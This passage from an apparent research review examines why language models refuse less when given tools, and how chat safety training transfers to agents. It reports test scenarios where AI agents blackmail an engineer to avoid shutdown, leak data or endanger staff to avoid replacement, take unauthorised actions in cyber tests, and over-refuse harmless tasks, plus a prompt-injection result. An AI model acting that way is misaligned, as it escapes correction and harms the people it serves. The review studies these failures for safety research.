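| Gemma-3-27B | 13 | 90 | 87 | 80 |
| Command R 7B | 12 | 34 | 29 | 92 |

Restoring the signal prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model. The 90% figure is for Gemma and is based on only about 40 calls. Across all five models, the intervention prevented about 125 of roughly 500 unsafe calls, or a quarter, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. The calls that models still made were nearly always unsafe. Llama's result fits the earlier measurement, because there was little missing signal to restore. But Llama made unsafe calls on 61% of these prompts, compared with 29% in the main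 test, so the two sets of results may not describe quite the same behaviour.

Making the signal stronger than it was in chat prevented more unsafe calls, but it also interfered with harmless requests. In Mistral and Llama, the strength that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of calls on harmless requests. In Mistral, a small increase lowered unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful prompts without reducing harmless tool use. In Command R, a small increase lowered them from 12% to 4% but raised over-refusal from 3% to 18%.

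The intervention may have prevented so few calls partly because the direction it restored was the wrong signal, or only one part of the right one. Removing a true refusal direction should make a model refuse less. In chat, removing this one lowered refusal from 68% to 33% in Command R, from 49% to 33% in Mistral and from 71% to 59% in Llama, but raised it from 78% to 94% in Qwen. In Gemma, removing a corrected version of the direction raised refusal from 66% to 100%. At the chosen layers, only Command R's direction passed a test that Arditi and colleagues used to check that removing a direction leaves harmless replies largely unchanged.

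### How a weaker signal and a higher threshold fit together

Both studies found that every model carried out some harmful requests with tools that it had refused in chat, and that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted its behaviour with tools. Both also found that the models' activations still distinguish more harmful from less harmful requests in the tool format. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-70B, and their internal measurements of it were similar. Rodríguez and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.26 between the model's harm directions in chat and with tools. Gupta and colleagues, who calculated their direction in much the same way but called it a refusal direction, found 0.21.

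Gupta and colleagues emphasise a weaker signal, which lowers h in the formula above, while Rodríguez and colleagues emphasise a higher threshold, which raises θ. Either change makes refusal less likely, and both could happen together.

Suppose the signal for the forged payroll email is 5 in chat, where the refusal threshold is 1, but 4 with tools, where the threshold is 6. Restoring the signal to 5 would still leave it below the threshold, so the model would not refuse. It would again refuse only requests whose signal in chat was above 6. This would explain why restoring the signal prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in four models. Gemma's result would also fit if its threshold had hardly moved, but the intervention may have just stopped it from using tools.

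This reading is plausible but untested. The studies used different requests and mostly different models, and the direction used in the restoration experiment wasn't a reliable refusal direction in every model. A direct test would measure a model's refusal threshold when it has tools, then raise its refusal signal above that threshold on some requests and to just below it on others. It would then check whether refusal returns only in the first group.

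### A default of calling tools

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for the higher threshold, although its experiments used only harmless requests. In Qwen3-8B, a tool call begins with a special marker, so the first token of the response determines whether the model calls a tool or replies in text. The researchers wrote pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in text when asked to "discuss" it.

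They then removed parts of the standing instructions and measured the probability of a call. A neutral request calls for neither action nor analysis.

| Instructions given to the model | Neutral request | Request to discuss or analyse |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool descriptions and call format | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Role and call format | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Call format only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Role and tool descriptions | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

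The text that explains how to format a tool call was enough to make the model call tools by default. Verbs such as "discuss" activated features that suppressed calls, while verbs such as "write" mostly did not. When the researchers switched off the five features that suppressed calls most, the model made calls on 25.5% of the requests to discuss or analyse, up from none. In all seven models tested, from three families, the difference between the verbs came more from suppressing calls than from promoting them.

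If harmful requests work the same way, a refusal in the tool format has to overcome an existing tendency to make a call, which is absent in chat. A moderate harm reading might then be enough to start a refusal in chat but not to stop a call, which would look like a higher threshold for refusal. Rodríguez and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, and its refusal rate fell from 97% to 54%. Researchers could check the idea in that model by measuring whether harmful requests activate features that make a call less likely, and whether these features are weaker for the requests it carries out.

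Making tools visible must do more than lead models to call them by default. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found that adding an unnecessary tool lowered six models' accuracy on easy, harmless questions from 98.2% to 63.5%, often without any tool call.

### How far the explanation reaches

Researchers can examine activations only in models whose weights they can obtain, so the findings about the threshold and the weakened signal come only from open-weight models. Takehi and colleagues also measured the drop in refusal in five proprietary models. Proprietary models still distinguish between harmful and harmless uses of a tool. Nawal and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 called a tool for 21% to 44% of harmful requests, compared with 93% to 99% of harmless ones.

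Rodríguez and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues also turned reasoning off where they could, and most of the models in both studies answered without a reasoning trace. GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons anyway, still refused less often with tools, but it was also the model in which the neuron results did not appear. Reasoning before each tool call could give a model another chance to recognise harm or to excuse it, and these experiments can't show which is more common.

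The tasks were short as well. Gupta and colleagues recorded each call but never carried it out, so no model could reconsider after seeing a result. Rodríguez and colleagues compared their single replies with complete AgentHarm runs of several steps. The refusal rates differed by 6 percentage points on average. Four models refused more often in the longer runs and four refused less often. Llama-3.1-8B's rate changed most, from 8% to 32%. A long run counted as a refusal if it ended in one, even if the model had already taken some steps towards the goal.

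The largest gap in the explanation is where the higher threshold comes from. Both studies used only finished models, so they can't show whether the models never learned to refuse in tool calls or lost that behavior in later training. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) investigates the second possibility. Testing saved copies from each stage of a model's training under the five conditions would show when refusal rates with tools begin to differ from those in chat.

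## Which safety training carries over from chat to agents

In October 2026, Nawal and colleagues directly tested whether refusal training in chat carries over to tool calls. They gave more of this training to the seven open-weight models that they had asked to use a given web page for a harmful purpose, then checked whether the models made fewer harmful calls.

### Written refusals and harmful tool calls

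The researchers fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 harmless instructions paired with helpful answers. The examples contained no tool descriptions or tool calls, and the harmful requests differed from the 296 in the test. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each model fetched the page. The harmless requests in the table asked for a summary of the page.

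| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9 | 28.4 | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5 | 29.7 | 99.7 | 94.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3 | 50.7 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2 | 28.0 | 100.0 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 | 0.0 | 95.3 | 0.0 |

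Training on written refusals can change whether a model calls a tool. After this training, harmful calls fell by 61.5 points in Mistral-Nemo, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B, and all three models still fetched the page for about 95% or more of the harmless requests. Llama-3.2-3B also made far fewer harmful calls, but it stopped fetching the page for almost one in five harmless requests.

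The other three runs provide little evidence either way. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool, and Qwen produced repeated tool-call tokens. The training examples answered harmless instructions in text as well, so a model could have learned to answer everything in text. That would fit the Granite and Mistral-7B results but not Qwen's. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, with the same settings and one random seed, and treat the three successes as a pilot result.

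The table also counts calls, not harmful answers. A model can fetch the page and then decline to use it, or give a harmful answer from memory, so the effect on harmful answers could be larger or smaller than the effect on calls.

A steering experiment may explain why the three successes differed in size. The researchers calculated a refusal direction from chats without the tool, steered the models along it when the tool was available, and subtracted the effect of steering in a random direction. Tool calls fell by 71.4 points in Mistral-Nemo, 33.3 in Hermes-3 and 5.8 in Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same order as the reductions after fine-tuning. In Qwen they rose by 11.9 points. Refusal learned in chat may transfer best in models that use a similar internal signal for written refusals and for tool calls. However, three models are a small sample, and the researchers chose the steering strength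 separately for each.

Even with a shared refusal signal, a model can refuse in writing and still make the harmful call. Before the extra training, 33.6% of harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. The share was highest in Mistral-Nemo, at 46.6%, although that model responded most to steering. If refusal has a higher threshold when tools are available, the signal could be strong enough to produce a written refusal but too weak to stop the call.

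Nawal and colleagues also examined which part of a harmful request discourages a call. They rewrote 147 requests in versions that kept or neutralised the topic, the requested operation and a detail that made the request specific. Replacing the operation with a neutral one, such as "describe", raised the call rate by an average of 19 points, compared with 8 for neutralising the topic and 7 for the detail. When they kept the topic but gave the request a protective or educational purpose, six of the seven models fetched the page at least 99.7% of the time. Most of these models were evidently responding to more than an alarming subject, though the rewriting also changed how natural and practical the requests sounded.

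Warnings worked less well than training. Adding a safety warning to both the standing instructions and the tool's description lowered harmful calls by 35.8 points in Hermes-3 and 16.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, but harmful calls rose slightly in Qwen.

### Chat advice and an agent's own misconduct

Anthropic found a stronger case of chat training affecting agents, but for a different kind of failure. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied misconduct that nobody had requested. In their tests, a Claude model works as an agent in a fictional company and has a goal that it can protect by acting unethically. For example, it might discover an engineer's plan to shut it down, along with private information it could use to blackmail the engineer. In other tests, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

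The researchers considered three reasons why Claude 4 models took such opportunities. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded misconduct, training for other abilities might have encouraged it, or the safety training might not have covered these situations, leaving the models to fall back on behavior learned in pretraining. They concluded that this gap in the safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough while people used the models mainly for chat.

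Some evidence concerns the character the model takes on. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training were partly tied to the name Claude. When the researchers also trained a base model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and left the later training unchanged, misconduct fell. This suggests that expectations from pretraining had influenced the model's behavior.

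They also found that behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, and took this as evidence against the other two explanations. But they ran that experiment on a smaller model, in environments designed to make the model harmless. The result is weaker evidence about training for coding and other abilities, and that training could still have contributed to Claude 4's misconduct.

The researchers first fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the test, using about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which an agent passed up an unethical opportunity. This lowered the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then had the model write its training responses under an added instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, and removed that instruction before training. These responses gave more ethical reasons for the same decision, and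 training on the best set lowered misconduct to about 3%.

The weak first result came from examples filtered to exclude misconduct. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found a related problem in a Gemini model that blackmailed in the same kind of scenario. Dropping certain small sets of prompts from its training data didn't remove the blackmail, but having a different model write the responses to those prompts did. Evidently, responses can pass on a tendency to misbehave even when they contain no misconduct for a filter to catch.

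Kutasov and colleagues found that the most efficient training data was ordinary chats in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gave advice. The model had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own. Training on three million tokens of these chats reduced misconduct in the agent tests to roughly 1%, as did training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling those tests.

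Most of the benefit came from what the advice said, not from the chat format alone. Claude drafted each piece of advice, then rewrote it after comparing it with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewrite, misconduct was 19%, close to the original 22%. None of this data included a reasoning trace, so the model learned from explanations in its visible answers.

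Training on advice also helped beyond these scenarios. On an older automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did better overall than the models trained on scenarios resembling the tests. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in released models. It had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which lacked that training. The two released models differ in other ways, so the audit is the cleaner comparison.

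### Adding tools that the model doesn't need

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the environments used to train a model to handle harmful requests. Most were originally chats in which the user made a harmful request or tried to get around refusals, with a short system prompt or none. The researchers kept the user's messages unchanged, added tool descriptions, and made the system prompts longer and more varied. The tools were not useful for the requests, and every environment included a human user.

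Mixing these environments into reinforcement learning sped up improvement on the misconduct tests. The researchers call the gain substantial in the study's introduction and small but significant in its results section. They changed the tools and the instructions together, so the gain can't be attributed to the tool descriptions alone.

Including unused tools in training could plausibly help with refusal too. A model that has learned to refuse only when its input lists no tools may treat a tool list as a sign that different behaviour applies. Training it to refuse harmful requests when tools are listed would teach it to ignore that difference. This fits Rodríguez and colleagues' finding that visible tools alone lowered refusal in eight models. Such training also takes less work, because the developer doesn't have to simulate what the tools do.

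However, when none of the available tools could serve the request, this method doesn't train the model to withhold a call that would work. For the payroll request, the model would learn to refuse when it has a weather tool, which may be easier than refusing when it has a mail tool.

### What misconduct tests can show about refusal

In the payroll request, the user has the harmful aim, and the model has to recognise it and decline. In the blackmail test, the user assigns ordinary work and the model comes up with the harmful act itself. A model could become less willing to blackmail for its own ends but stay just as willing to send a forged email for someone else.

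A model that never misbehaves in these misconduct tests can still fail to refuse a user's harmful task. Opus 4.5, the first released model for which Anthropic used the new methods, had a perfect score on the misconduct tests but failed to refuse about 12% of the malicious tasks in Anthropic's computer-use tests.

The study can show that moving from chat to tools doesn't by itself prevent safety training from transferring. Advice given in text changed what an agent did with tools, and the diagnosis of a gap in coverage would apply equally to refusal. Researchers could test this by giving the same trained versions of Sonnet 4 the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, along with harmless tasks to measure over-refusal.

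Later Claude models also misbehaved outside the scenarios of this study. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems or took other unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. It blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

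### Teaching the principles before the examples

If models fall back on pretraining when safety examples don't cover a situation, developers can try to change what they fall back on. One method is midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model is trained on documents about how an AI should behave, in the same way it was trained on ordinary text during pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues lowered one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by using documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs acting well. In a related experiment, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

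*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such documents change what a model learns from later examples. Two copies of Llama-3.1-8B were given different documents. One set attributed a preference for certain cheeses to their low price, the other to their connection with America. Both copies then learned from the same chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions in politics. The chats fit either principle, and the documents determined which one the model applied elsewhere.

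The researchers then applied this method to agent misconduct. They wrote a specification about self-preservation and protecting one's goals, trained two models on documents discussing it, and fine-tuned them on single-turn chats. In the tests, each model acted as an email agent that discovered it might be replaced and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The comparison method, modelled on the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, used chats with reasoning traces but no documents. The table gives misconduct rates in percent.

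| Model | Before | Chats with reasoning traces | Documents, then chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

Training on chats without tools again changed how agents behaved, but most of the improvement in Qwen2.5 depended on the documents. These documents addressed the motives the test was designed to provoke, so the experiment doesn't show that general advice about good behaviour would work as well.

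The advantage of using documents also shrank as the number of chats grew. Documents reduced the number of chat examples needed by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and on whether the chats contained reasoning. But training Qwen3 on up to 80,000 chats with reasoning traces brought misconduct close to zero without any documents.

Explanations reduced a problem similar to the excuses in *Self-Jailbreaking*. After training on a specification that contained only rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced this to 2%, while adding the same length of more detailed rules reduced it to 12%. Both changes lowered misconduct overall.

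OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well and another on 230,000 about AIs choosing badly. They gave a third copy no documents. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and similar subjects, without any safety training.

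On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order, and the one trained on good examples scored best. On most chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad documents performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy without documents. On agent tests, which measured secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

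The two experiments differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents. Li and colleagues found that using documents and chats together had a much larger effect than using either alone. OpenAI's documents also described fictional choices, while Li and colleagues' documents discussed principles that were then applied in the chats.

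The results partly agree on blackmail. In OpenAI's chat version of the blackmail scenario, the copy trained on good documents behaved better than the one trained on bad documents, and both did substantially better than the copy without documents. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misconduct at all may make the issue more prominent to a model. That would explain why even bad examples helped, but it also means that an improvement after midtraining doesn't prove the model adopted the principles in the documents.

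### Lasting is different from generalizing

Fine-tuning a safety-trained chat model can weaken its refusals, even when the data is harmless. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected the same in agents but found that most of the safety training survived later training for helpfulness.

The experiment used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools and separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Most requests are legitimate but risky to carry out carelessly. In one, a user asks the model to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen2.5-7B guessed 1,500 milligrams and entered it in the record. After safety training, it asked for the dose. Refusing is often the wrong response in this test, for example when a user wants to send firefighters to a burning building.

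All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety, typically because they acted at the first opportunity. For four of them, Plaut then used preference training in two stages, first for safety and then for helpfulness. Half of the tasks served for training and the other half for testing. The measure of how much safety survived is

persistence = (S_both − S_helpful) ÷ (S_safe − S_helpful)

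Here S_both is the safety score after both stages, S_safe the score after safety training alone, and S_helpful the score after helpfulness training alone. For example, scores of 2.4, 2.6 and 1.4 would give a persistence of 1.0 ÷ 1.2, or about 83%. The measured average was 84%. When helpfulness training came first, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived safety training.

The safety-trained models did lose helpfulness. Across all the training runs, changes in safety and helpfulness were strongly and negatively correlated, and training on both at once didn't produce a model that was good at both. The tasks do allow a model to be both safe and helpful, since GPT-5.1 scored about 2.5 for safety and 2.6 for helpfulness without this training. Plaut also can't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, in which case it would mean little that the effects of safety training survived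 it.

Lindsey (December 2026), writing for an Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, gave a more pessimistic assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement comes from experience with Anthropic's models rather than a single controlled experiment, but the company's own incidents give it some support.

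The two findings are compatible, because Plaut measured whether safety lasts and Lindsey describes whether it generalizes. Plaut's test tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks, so a model could stay cautious on such tasks through further training and still behave carelessly with unfamiliar tools. Sonnet 4.5 similarly avoided blackmail in scenarios like those in its training but misbehaved elsewhere. The results with advice and documents show that broader transfer is possible, and the gap between 19% and 1% shows how much it can depend on details of the training data.

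### Training the choice between acting and refusing

Developers can also train an agent to refuse at the point where it chooses its next action. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, MOSAIC, developed at Microsoft. The agent first writes a plan. It may then write a safety check covering the possible harm, whether the action is reversible and what earlier tool results have revealed. Finally, it calls a tool, answers in text or calls a special refusal tool, which ends the task and records a reason. The refusal tool means the model no longer has to leave the tool format to decline.

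The researchers trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning on about 2,000 agent tasks, some harmful and some harmless. The model made four attempts at each task. A language model compared the attempts in pairs, and each attempt earned 1 point for every attempt it beat and half a point for a tie. Suppose that, on the payroll request, one attempt refuses immediately, another refuses after looking up the payroll office's address, a third refuses after also looking up the colleague's employee number, and the last sends the email. If the comparisons favoured earlier refusal, these attempts would earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. A score based only on whether the email was sent would be the same for all three refusals. Smaller terms in the reward encouraged correct formatting and discouraged long replies.

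The next table shows refusal rates on AgentHarm before and after training, in percent. The training tasks came from a different collection. The last column is the harm gap, in percentage points.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 → 87 | 13 → 15 | 61 → 72 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86 → 89 | 13 → 23 | 73 → 66 |
| Phi-4 | 94 → 88 | 43 → 19 | 51 → 69 |

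Qwen2.5 became better at refusing harmful tasks, with almost no increase in over-refusal. Phi-4 had refused far too much, and training corrected this but made it slightly more likely to comply with harmful tasks. Phi-4 also became easier to mislead with malicious instructions inserted into its input, which succeeded 28% of the time in one test, up from 19%. Qwen3 refused more tasks, both harmful and harmless, and became worse at telling the two apart. On another set of harmless tasks, however, it completed 85%, up from 44%, partly because it stopped getting stuck in long reasoning.

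When Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 with the refusal tool but without the separate safety check, it refused only 59% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% with the check. When they kept the check but scored each attempt by itself, the rate was 79%. For this model, the explicit safety check evidently mattered more than the scoring method. That doesn't hold for every model. After training, Qwen3 wrote a safety check on just 0.1% of its turns and still refused most harmful tasks.

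The researchers also gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the check and the refusal tool without training them. Recorded refusal rates on harmful tasks rose from zero to 92% for GPT-4o and 91% for GPT-5. The zero probably understates how often these models declined. GPT-4o refused about half of the tasks in the original AgentHarm tests, and GPT-5 had a harm score of only 0.11 out of 1 when its recorded refusal rate was zero. GPT-4o's harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07, so its improvement was more than a change in how the researchers counted refusals. GPT-5's fell only from 0.11 to 0.06, and it also refused 24% of harmless tasks with the refusal tool.
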